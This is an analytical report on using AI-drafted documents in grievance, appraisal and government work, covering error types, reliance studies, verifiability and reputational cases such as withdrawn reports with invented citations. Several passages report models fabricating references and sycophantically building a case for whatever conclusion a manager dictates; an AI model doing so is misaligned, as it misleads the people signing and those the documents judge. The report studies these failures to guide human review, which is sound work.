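# Relying on AI-Drafted Documents in High-Stakes Administrative Work: Verifiability, Reputational Risk and the Limits of Human Review

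## Administrative work drafted by AI and signed by a person

High-stakes administrative work produces documents that decide or record something important about a person, or that a public body acts on. Examples are an employer's decision on an employee's grievance, an appraisal that will decide next year's pay, an ombudsman's answer to a complaint, and a report that a ministry publishes and then acts on. Large language models, programs that produce prose by predicting what is likely to come next, now write the first draft of some of these documents. A member of staff then reads the text and signs it.

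The reasons in such a document matter as much as the result, because an appeal challenges the reasons. Ascher and Lewis make this point in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* about American federal agencies, which must disclose the grounds for their actions and defend those grounds in court. If a drafting tool misstates or ignores evidence in the record, the error is in the text that the judges will read.

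### From file to signature

In draft-and-review, an AI system writes a document and a named person checks and approves it. Suppose an employee complains that her manager twice refused her leave and told colleagues she was unreliable. The letter giving the outcome of her complaint goes through six steps.

1. File: an investigator collects the complaint, the emails, the interview notes and the leave policy.
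2. Prompt: someone gives the model all or part of that file, with an instruction to write an outcome letter.
3. Draft: the model returns a letter that looks finished.
4. Review: a named person reads the letter and, ideally, compares it with the file.
5. Signature: that person, or a superior who has read less of the file, approves the letter.
6. Issue: the organisation sends it. Any error still in the letter at this point is an escaped error.

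A draft can go wrong before the model writes anything. The investigator may have missed a witness, or whoever wrote the prompt may have left out half the emails to save time. The prompt may also dictate the conclusion ("explain why we do not uphold the grievance"). *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns of sycophancy, these models' systematic tendency to agree with the user. A manager who asks for a rejection can therefore expect a confident case for rejection, whatever the interview notes contain.

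### Why fluent text can be false

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace confident falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. In the first, developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't, so it may produce a plausible but wrong date when the training text lacks a birthday or contains it only once. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

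Later training reduces the problem, but developers then choose between models largely on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is three-quarters for a three-point penalty and zero for no penalty.

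A model's training text does not record what one employee said to another on 3 March. If the interview notes are in the prompt, the model can draw on them, and the risk of invented details presumably falls. If the file lacks a date that the letter needs, the model is still under pressure to guess, and a reader cannot tell from the prose that the date is a guess. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that such text is not written with intent to deceive. She suggests that its fluency and authoritative tone may be what persuades readers, but adds that researchers have yet to test this properly.

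### Four kinds of error

The word "hallucination", which people often use for all of these errors, is too broad for a reviewer, because an invented email and a missing witness require quite different searches.

A fabrication is a statement, quotation or source with no support in the file or anywhere else. For example, the outcome letter quotes an email of 9 March that nobody sent, and the reviewer looks for the email and fails to find it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written notes of medical consultations, uses much the same test. It counts as fabricated any fact, name, date or dose that is absent from the transcript and that a reader could not reasonably infer from it.

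A misstatement misreports the content of a real source. One witness said she had not heard the manager's remark, but the letter reports her as saying he never made it. The medical study gives the example of a note that records an uncle's illness as the father's. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) describes an answer about Canadian benefits law that assigned the applicant a responsibility the source document explicitly gave to the government's Commission. A quick check that the source exists will not catch these errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes citations to works that do not exist from citations to real works that do not support the claim.

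An omission is a relevant fact or argument in the file that the draft leaves out. For example, every sentence in a letter may be true, yet the letter never mentions a second witness who heard the remark. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, argues that a reader can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in a text points to what is absent from it. This holds for a head of department who signs without having opened the file, but an investigator who interviewed the second witness will notice at once that the letter leaves her out.

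The last kind is the unsupported judgement, a conclusion that the evidence does not justify. An example is the statement that "the manager acted reasonably throughout" when nobody looked into the refusals of leave. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court work, includes an example from a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. One output contained no invented facts about the case, but it stated its own conclusion on a legal question that the Court had resolved on a different basis.

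These types of error are hard to separate in practice. In the same Korean case, a model accepted a summary saying that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court's reasoning, when the Court had rejected it. *TriBench-Ko* classifies this error as a hallucination, but under the definitions above it is a misstatement. Studies label errors differently, which is enough by itself to make many of their error rates hard to compare.

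### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

How much damage an error does depends on what the person who signs does with the draft. Williams distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, which is the act of using its output. A tired manager may distrust the model and still sign the letter it drafted.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance can be just as harmful. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results. Similarly, a manager might rewrite a fair appraisal because an AI drafted it, and get the sales figures wrong in the process.

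In draft-and-review work, accepting a wrong output should count as over-reliance only if adequate checking would have led the reviewer to reject or correct it. Someone who carefully checks a letter against a file containing a forged email has missed an error but has not over-relied on the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that also includes handing over decisions inappropriately. Under that definition, a manager over-relies if he lets the model choose an employee's rating, even if the rating is fair.

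Williams measures appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Neither rate is enough alone. If 90 of 100 draft letters are sound, a supervisor who signs all 100 unread makes the right decision 90 times and accepts every sound letter, but catches none of the ten bad ones.

Laboratory studies often measure something slightly different from the review of a draft. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a typical design in which participants decide alone, then see the AI's advice and either keep or change their decision. Over-reliance here means switching from a right answer to a wrong one. A person reviewing a draft letter often has no answer of their own yet, because the draft is the first account of the case they read. Care is therefore needed in applying such results to offices, including results on automation bias, the tendency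 to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

### How common the practice is

There is good data on how many people use AI at work, but poor data on how many use it to draft administrative documents. Gallup (2026), which surveys a random sample of American employees, reports that in August 2026, 16% used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. About half (49%) said their organisation had brought in AI tools, while 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for them. Because these figures cover every use of AI at work, they give only a loose upper bound on drafting and do not show how many managers write appraisals with AI. No official survey from 2026 seems to measure this.

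The evidence on managers comes mostly from news reports and vendors' polls. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase lets managers use AI to help write performance reviews, and that AI is used this way at other companies whether or not employers approve. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, an undated poll of 1,342 American managers, reported that six in ten rely on AI for decisions about their staff. Resume Builder sells services to job-seekers, so its headline figure deserves little weight compared with Gallup's.

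The best data on AI use in public bodies comes from the courts. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. He also cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, though detectors make mistakes. For government agencies, the evidence is mainly of plans. Ascher and Lewis describe a proposal by the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI in rescinding half of all federal regulations, but they do not know what became of it. They also describe reports that Department of Transportation officials want Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules in minutes.

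### How often current models err

No single error rate exists for document work, because the rate depends heavily on the task.

Models do worst when asked for something they have no access to. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. The five models first released in 2026 invented the reference in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Many of the remaining responses cited a real paper but got details wrong, typically giving the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Lawyers have already faced sanctions for citing cases that models invented. An office runs the same risk if it lets a model add policy references or precedents from memory.

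Models are much better at refusing to invent answers when they are given the document. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), an analyst firm's own test, asked models for figures that a long document did not contain. GPT-5.5 resisted fabricating an answer 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Yet Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models in the study by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2%, largely because it declined about half the requests. A model's record on one task is therefore a weak guide to its record on another.

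Summaries are closer to what a grievance letter requires. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) had people rate human summaries and those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which was which. On scales of one to five, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT and Claude on coherence. The gaps are modest, but they could mislead anyone who judges a draft by how well it reads. The software company Vectara's leaderboard for summaries gave Claude Opus 4.7 a hallucination rate of 12.0%, according to the website CodingFleet. That figure is hard to check because Vectara keeps its test documents private, and the company sells products in this market. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual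 Accuracy* reported that models of late 2025 scored between 62% and 74% on Google's FACTS benchmark for staying faithful to a supplied document.

When a model has the source file, it seems to omit facts more often than it invents them. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches for gaps in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians judged the ten most likely gaps in each of 25 summaries, and in 24 of the summaries both confirmed at least one clinically important omission. They often disagreed about individual candidates. Both accepted 71 of the 250, and at least one accepted 141. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from an earlier generation of models, showed the same imbalance in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). When they answered questions about cancer research papers, they made 67 and 68 omissions, measured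 against experts' answers, and no fabrications.

Revising a document with a model can introduce new errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and paired each editing instruction with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. An editor that made no mistakes would end with the original document. On the researchers' similarity scores, the three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content after two edits and about a quarter after twenty. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing marked where they were. Laban and colleagues caution that the absolute scores reflect a demanding set-up, with irrelevant documents mixed in. A letter sent back to the model twice for a softer tone is closer to the two-edit figure, but a reviewer who checked only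 the first version would miss any errors introduced since.

None of these tests used grievance files or staff appraisals, so the error rate for such letters is unknown. The results still make it unsafe to assume that a draft is free of error, so the person who signs it has to check it. Where a judge adopts a model rule written by New York's courts, signing an AI-assisted filing certifies that the signer carefully reviewed it. The DOGE proposal set aside 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal a regulation. Both arrangements put a person's name on the document, but the name alone is little evidence that anyone compared the text with the file. Under what conditions does a person's signature make such a draft safe to use?

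## What makes a draft verifiable

A signature can make a draft safer only if the person signing can tell which of its statements are wrong. A statement's verifiability is how fully a given person can establish whether it is correct, and how much effort that takes. It depends on the statement, who is checking it and what evidence they can reach. For example, a letter might state, "Your manager refused your second request for leave on 14 March." An investigator with the manager's emails open can check this in a minute, and the employee can probably check it from memory, but a head of department who has only the letter cannot check it at all.

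*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) connects verifiability to older research on groups. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos asked when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. They called this demonstrability and gave four conditions for it. The group must share a language or set of rules for the problem, and must have enough information to solve it. Members who could not have solved it themselves must know enough to recognise a solution. And the member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An office can easily fail to meet these conditions, because a head of department may lack the file or may not know the leave policy well enough to notice a misreading. The last condition is hard to apply to a language model, because any demonstration it offers is more text that someone has to check.

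Verifiability comes in degrees, and sometimes a check can confirm a claim but not refute it. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says there is a route through a maze and draws it. Following the line is much quicker than solving the maze. But if the line goes through a wall, the reader learns only that this route fails, since there may be another. Similarly, finding an email in the file shows that somebody sent it, but failing to find it may only mean that the investigator never collected it.

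### Accuracy, explainability, traceability and confidence

How often a model is right is separate from whether anyone can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting pictures into 1,000 classes with the help of an AI that is correct only 10% of the time, but whose correct answers they can always recognise. They accept those answers and do the rest themselves. The one who would have scored 80% alone scores 82%, and the one who would have scored 50% scores 55%. Even a very poor model helps a little if its answers are easy to check (leaving aside the time spent checking them). If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody can spot its errors, every error gets through.

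Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tried to measure whether a language model's justification helps readers judge its answer or merely convinces them to accept it. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. Their measure is the average, across the four groups, of the share of answers that readers judge correctly after seeing the justification. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

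Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score lowest, mainly because readers were worse at judging their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers that raters prefer makes their wrong answers more convincing. The evidence is limited because the "readers" were mostly small language models standing in for people, the questions covered mathematics and general knowledge, and the seven models are older than those now in use. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a better model will produce letters that are easier to check.

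Explainability is how well a person can understand the way a system reached its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes that process. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A tool might faithfully report which words in the interview notes most influenced its finding against an employee, but the reviewer would still not know whether the finding was right. A page reference that the model added afterwards may not show how it wrote the sentence, but the reviewer can use it to check the sentence against the page.

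Traceability is the ability to follow a statement back to its source. It usually makes checking easier, so people easily confuse it with verifiability. But a reviewer still has to read the source to catch a misstatement, and can't find an omission by tracing because the draft contains no statement to trace.

If models hedged exactly where they were wrong, a reviewer could go straight to the doubtful sentences. Zhu and colleagues tested selective hedging by rewriting models' least confident answers to sound uncertain. The gain was typically below 0.02 on their scale, and hedging every answer worked at least as well. Their explanation is that models often fail to detect their own errors.

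### When explanations help

Many AI tools now attach reasons to their answers. Fok and Weld claim that such explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They measure improvement by complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

They compare two explanations that look alike. In the first, an AI is asked where Einstein was born, answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is favourable, answers "yes" and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The passage is real, but the review later calls the film terrible, so a reader who checks only the highlight will accept a wrong answer. The highlight is enough in the first case because one sentence can prove a birthplace, whereas the verdict of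 a review depends on the whole of it.

To support the claim, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, including maze solving and trivia questions. Explanations clearly produced complementary performance only in those five. Another 21 tasks showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the team beat both the person and the AI, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The tasks without a clear gain included predicting reoffending, lending and treating sepsis, which are closer to serious office work than mazes are.

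The match is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, apparently after the results were published. A critic could say they were inclined to call an explanation verifiable if it had worked, so new experiments are a better test.

The closest study comes from Australia's national science agency. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. They planted false answers so that about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the other figures and assumes that exactly 30% of the answers in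 each group were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The small differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who read explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers as well as nearly all the right ones, and they were no less confident in their judgements than the others.

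This is good support for Fok and Weld, with some reservations. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, so most of its explanations supported the answer whether or not it was right. The participants had no professional stake in the result, and the explanation group could not look at the article. A reviewer who had an explanation and also opened the file might do better.

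Other studies support this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations to sources were associated with less over-reliance. In the only part of the study by Zhu and colleagues that used people, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the model's justification and 80.9% of the time with it. Outside evidence did help on general-knowledge questions. When a stronger model checked each claim in a justification and the researchers' system marked the doubtful ones in the text, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. For someone reviewing a letter, then, the model's explanation of why its finding is sound is probably worse than nothing, but the relevant page of the interview notes is useful.

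*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes the realistic user of LLM explanations as someone qualified to follow the reasoning but unable to verify the answer on their own. A senior manager signing a letter about a case she did not investigate is in this position.

### Four ways of working with a chatbot

Reviewers cannot check everything equally thoroughly, so they have to weigh verifiability against what is at stake. *Beware of Botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) offers the best-known framework for doing this. "Botshit" is the paper's word for false chatbot output that a person uses uncritically in a task. The framework borrows from risk managers, who assess a fault by how much damage it would do and how likely someone is to detect it. It sorts chatbot use at work into four modes, each with its own main risk, according to how much the truth of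 the response matters for the task and how easy it is to verify.

| Mode | Verifying the response | Its truth | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | Hard | Crucial | Planning a large investment in a new industry | Miscalibration: trusting the response too much or too little |
| Automated | Easy | Crucial | Pre-approving bank loans | Routinisation: the person overseeing the work stops paying attention |
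| Augmented | Hard | Unimportant | Generating ideas | Ignorance: overlooking useful or harmful output |
| Autonomous | Easy | Unimportant | Answering routine customer enquiries | Black boxing: not understanding how the tool works or where its limits lie |

Hannigan and colleagues suggest a remedy for each risk. To guard against miscalibration, they advise keeping a running record of how accurate and useful the responses have been. To guard against routinisation, they suggest that people regularly do some of the work by hand, even when they don't need to, so that they stay alert. They advise users of autonomous chatbots to learn how the tool works, and managers to build chatbots into routine decision-making so that people don't overlook good ideas. They acknowledge that the four modes are not exhaustive and can overlap.

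The framework is useful because it stops an office from treating all AI output alike. For example, a list of suggestions for the staff party does not need to be verified. However, the framework is conceptual, and the article does not test whether people who follow it make fewer mistakes.

It also leaves out several things that matter for a grievance letter. It classifies whole tasks and responses, but one letter can contain a date that anyone could check and a finding that almost nobody could. Hannigan and colleagues treat ease of verification largely as a feature of the subject matter, and say little about how it varies between checkers. They write about false content but hardly discuss omissions. They recognise that nobody can yet verify a forecast, but a judgement of fairness differs because no later event will settle it. For crucial work that is hard to verify, they advise critical thinking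 and extra safeguards, but they don't say when checking takes so much effort that a person should write the document instead.

### A grievance letter, sentence by sentence

Suppose a model has drafted the outcome letter for the employee whose manager twice refused her leave and, she says, told colleagues that she was unreliable. The investigator's file includes 200 pages of emails and staff rotas. The main part of this invented letter is below.

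1. "Your manager refused your second request for leave on 14 March."
2. "Ms Hall, who sits at the next desk, told the investigator: 'I never heard him call her unreliable.'"
3. "Clause 7.2 of the leave policy allows a manager to refuse leave if fewer than three staff would remain on duty."
4. "The emails and rotas show that the team was short of staff throughout the spring."
5. "There was no other relevant evidence."
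6. "We found your manager's account of the conversation more credible than yours."
7. "A reminder to your manager about his tone is a proportionate response."

An email of refusal dated 12 March would show that the date in the letter is wrong. Anyone with the file can check for one in a minute. The employee could also spot the error from memory, but only after the organisation has sent her the letter, when the error has already escaped review.

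A reviewer can easily catch an invented quotation by searching the interview notes for Ms Hall's words. A selective quotation is harder to catch because the reviewer has to read the passage around it. If the notes continue "but I had my headphones on most of that week", the sentence in the draft is misleading even though every quoted word is accurate. If the investigator wrote down her words incorrectly, only Ms Hall or someone else who was in the room could know.

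To check the policy clause, the reviewer needs to open the policy and find out whether clause 7.2 exists, has this wording and was in force in March. This takes a few minutes and some knowledge. A human resources officer may remember that the clause covers annual leave and that the employee had asked for carer's leave, while a manager from another department might compare the wording, find that it matches exactly and move on.

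**The summary of 200 pages.** A single rota showing a full team in April would refute "throughout the spring", but no single page could confirm it. At two minutes a page, reading everything takes six hours and forty minutes. Sampling is faster but much less reliable. If five of the 200 pages contradict the summary and the reviewer reads 20 at random, she has about a 59% chance of missing all five. The investigator, who has already read the file, may notice the error at once. Irons and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. People judged lists and summaries less accurately than single facts, and the AI's explanations did the most harm on these longer answers.

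**The claim that nothing else was relevant** is false if the letter overlooks even one relevant item, such as an interview with a second witness who heard the remark. Someone who reads the whole file can find the interview if it is there, but will not learn of the witness if the investigator never spoke to her. The employee and her colleagues could identify the witness, but they may not see the letter until it is final, or at all. The model cannot draw on evidence that nobody gave it either. It could truthfully write "the documents supplied contain no other evidence on this point", a narrower claim that a reader can test against the file.

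A recording of the conversation would settle the finding on credibility, but there almost never is one. Without a recording, only the employee and the manager know what was said, and they disagree. If the letter gives reasons for the finding, a reviewer can still test them, for instance by checking whether the manager's account changed between his first and second interviews. The words "we found" also mean that somebody weighed the two accounts and reached a view. If nobody did so before the model wrote the sentence, the sentence is false even if the manager is telling the truth. Apart from anything fair-procedure law may require, the person signing has to ask the investigator whether she reached that view.

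A reviewer can check the inputs to a judgement of proportionality, such as how the organisation dealt with similar complaints and what its disciplinary policy allows, but no document could prove the judgement itself wrong in the way that an email can disprove a date. Proportionality is what Laughlin and Adamopoulos call a judgmental task, which calls for an evaluation and succeeds when people reach agreement. They distinguish it from an intellective task, such as arithmetic, where people can demonstrate that an answer is correct. Fok and Weld apply this distinction to decisions made with AI. Appraisal ratings are even harder to verify, because they often lack an agreed standard.

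A variation on the maze example shows how a draft could help a reviewer judge proportionality. Suppose an AI identifies the nearest of three exits and draws the path to it. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation will not help much, because a person cannot tell that the path is the shortest without seeing the others. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, a reviewer cannot easily judge whether a reminder is proportionate if the draft makes the case only for a reminder. A draft that also made the case for a formal warning and for mediation would help her more, although she would still have to choose among them.

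A reviewer might need ten minutes to check the date, quotation and policy clause. The finding on credibility and the claim about relevant evidence probably matter most to the employee, but a reviewer cannot confirm either by reading the letter.

### The argument from verifiability

The example suggests a general rule that an AI draft is safe in serious work only if someone can check it with less effort than it would take to write. The argument for this rule has four premises.

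1. In serious work, an escaped error can do enough harm that the organisation must keep such errors rare.
2. Language models make errors, and the prose does not show where they are.
3. Errors will therefore stay rare only if someone finds them before the document goes out, which requires enough evidence, skill and time to check the statements that matter.
4. If adequate checking costs as much as writing, the organisation will not keep paying for it.

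The first premise is hard to dispute, since an employee may lose a job or a reputation over a false finding. The second depends on the error rates in current tests, and might no longer hold if models became accurate enough. The objection from track records below is based on that possibility. An organisation might challenge the third premise by using software to find the errors. Some software may do this well for dates and quotations, but it cannot look for a witness nobody interviewed.

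The fourth premise is the weakest, because it is about how organisations behave. A draft that takes more work to check than to write is pointless but not unsafe if somebody does check it. It becomes unsafe because offices adopt these tools to save time, and when adequate checking would use up the time saved, the easiest way to keep the saving is to check less. The plan to give a reviewer 12 minutes for each AI-generated proposal to repeal an American regulation suggests that this worry is realistic, though one plan is weak evidence about organisations in general.

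The rule also depends on whose time is compared. Suppose an investigator who has read the file needs 90 minutes to write the letter without AI and 30 minutes to check a draft, so the draft saves an hour. If the organisation instead sends the AI's draft directly to a head of department who has not read the file, she needs almost seven hours of reading before she can check it properly. The draft has then replaced 90 minutes of writing with most of a day's checking, and in practice she will probably skim the letter and sign it. The rule fails whenever AI drafting moves responsibility for the text from someone who knows the case to someone who does not.

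Satisfying the rule is necessary but not sufficient. A letter may take much less effort to check than to write, and still nobody may have the time or inclination to check it. Some sentences also call for a judgment rather than a check. An investigator cannot verify her own finding on credibility by reading a draft of it. She has to make the finding first, and then the model can help her word it. The rule therefore works better for individual statements than for whole letters. A model could sensibly draft the chronology and the policy references, while the investigator decides whom she believes and what should follow.

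### Are human drafts any easier to check?

One objection is that all of this applies equally to a letter written by a person. A head of department who signs an investigator's letter faces the same 200 pages and rarely reads them, yet nobody concludes that investigators should stop writing letters.

The objection is right that two identical letters are equally hard to check against the file. But an investigator who writes "there was no other relevant evidence" has normally read the file and interviewed the witnesses, so her statement is some evidence that this is true. She also has reason to be careful, since she may have to defend the letter at an appeal. If the head of department asks why the letter does not mention the second witness, the investigator can answer from memory of the interview. The head of department can put the same question to a model, but its answer would be more generated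 text, and the experiments above give little reason to think that it would help.

The objection does hold against a careless human process. If the investigator skimmed the file and copied most of the letter from the last case, and her manager signs whatever she sends, an AI draft may be no worse and may well be better. Nobody seems to have measured error rates for grievance letters written by people, so nobody can say how common such carelessness is. The comparison also shows how much ordinary administration already relies on trusting authors instead of checking texts. Supporters of AI drafting can fairly ask why a model could not earn the same trust.

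### Can a good track record replace checking?

People do not check a pocket calculator by hand, because calculators have proved reliable. Fok and Weld's own account of reliance partly supports this objection. They reject the common view that relying on an AI is appropriate only when its answer turns out to be correct, since nobody can know that at the time. They propose strategy-graded reliance instead, under which relying on the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it errs.

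This works only if the error rate is known. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much evidence that takes. If auditors examine *k* drafts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*. In his example, an error that gets past review takes ten hours to fix, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Showing that a model is that reliable requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. An organisation with 40 grievances a year would need almost nine years to do this, and its supplier would replace the model long before then.

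The calculation also assumes that the audit finds every error. If auditors catch only half of the defective drafts, the organisation needs about 700 clean results to make the same claim. The problem is worse for grievance letters, because the errors auditors are most likely to miss are the serious ones. An auditor who works from the same incomplete file as the model will pass a letter that ignores a witness nobody interviewed.

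Weather forecasts can be scored because the forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Hannigan and colleagues cite forecasting as the model of good practice when they recommend keeping a record of a chatbot's accuracy, but a grievance letter usually produces no such feedback. The employee may accept a wrong decision because she is tired of the dispute, or because she never learns what the letter omitted. Appeals give some feedback, but only on the cases that people choose to appeal, and an appeal panel may repeat the original mistake. An employer could therefore send 300 letters, see no successful appeals, and still have made many bad decisions.

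A model's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A model may draft a hundred ordinary complaints about leave correctly and then mishandle the one that involves a disability. The reviewer would have to recognise the unusual case, which she can do only if she knows something about it that is not in the draft.

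A good track record can justify less checking where errors come to light quickly and the volume is high, as with dates copied from emails. An organisation that processes thousands of these dates could audit a sample and trust the rest, though each one takes little effort to check anyway. A reliable record would save the most work on findings about credibility and claims of completeness, but organisations seldom get the feedback they need to build one.

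## Reputational risk and who bears it

Organisations get one kind of feedback on their documents when an outsider finds and publicises an error. Reputational risk is the expected loss of standing with the public, staff, courts or clients if an error, or the use of AI itself, becomes known.

Reputational risk is distinct from legal liability, which is what a court, regulator or contract can force the organisation to do or pay, and from harm to the person the document concerns. An employee who accepts a wrong grievance decision without appealing has suffered an injustice, but nobody sues and the employer's reputation is intact. Conversely, if a report on hospital staffing cites an invented paper for a claim that happens to be true, the press may criticise it harshly even though no patient is worse off. An employer can therefore manage its reputational risk well without protecting its staff.

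### Three factors

For a single document, the risk from errors is roughly the product of three factors:

risk = *p* × *d* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a document goes out with an error, *d* is the chance that an outsider then finds it, and *c* is the resulting damage to the organisation's reputation. As an invented example, suppose 30% of public reports and 30% of grievance letters go out with a serious error, and outsiders find half of the errors in reports but only 2% of those in letters. The chance of exposure is then 15% for a report and 0.6% for a letter. If exposure were equally damaging in both cases, an organisation that cared only about its reputation would worry about the report 25 times as much, even though the error in the letter might lead to someone losing her job.

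Reviewing a document before issuing it lowers *p*. The chance of discovery depends mostly on who can read the document and what they need to check it. The reaction is the hardest of the three to predict, because it depends on the subject, how much depended on the error, and what the organisation says when someone first asks about it.

### Invented references in official documents

South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 and withdrew it later that month. According to the news site iAfrica, a letter from the civil rights group Article One identified at least six of the draft's 67 sources as AI hallucinations. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that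 he admitted his department had missed them before asking the public for comments, and that he called the affair "a major embarrassment". The error was especially awkward because the draft proposed several new bodies to oversee AI. Nobody seems to have shown that any of its proposals depended on the false sources, but the government withdrew the whole document. iAfrica describes this as the first time a government has formally done so over AI hallucinations.

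The best-documented case is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, because freedom of information requests have made both sides' letters public. The report, dated 4 July 2025, assessed the computer system that helps enforce welfare recipients' obligations. On 22 August a journalist wrote to the department about errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently did not exist either. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. According to the journalist, the report used Carney's article to support a point about modular software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

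In a letter of 2 September to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte traced the errors to two small jobs at the end of the project. Staff had given an AI tool a prepared summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. They had also given a tool the full source list and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the house style. The client had approved the use of AI to analyse computer code, a far more ambitious task, but HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* points out that this approval did not cover these jobs. Formatting probably looked too trivial to worry about, but a model may guess when a citation is missing a detail. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output before using it and corrected some errors, though not all.

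Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, replied that the errors created reputational risk for her department as well as for Deloitte. She also disputed the firm's claim that it had told the department what caused them. Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references, she wrote, but had never mentioned that AI was responsible. She demanded the immediate return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because of the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

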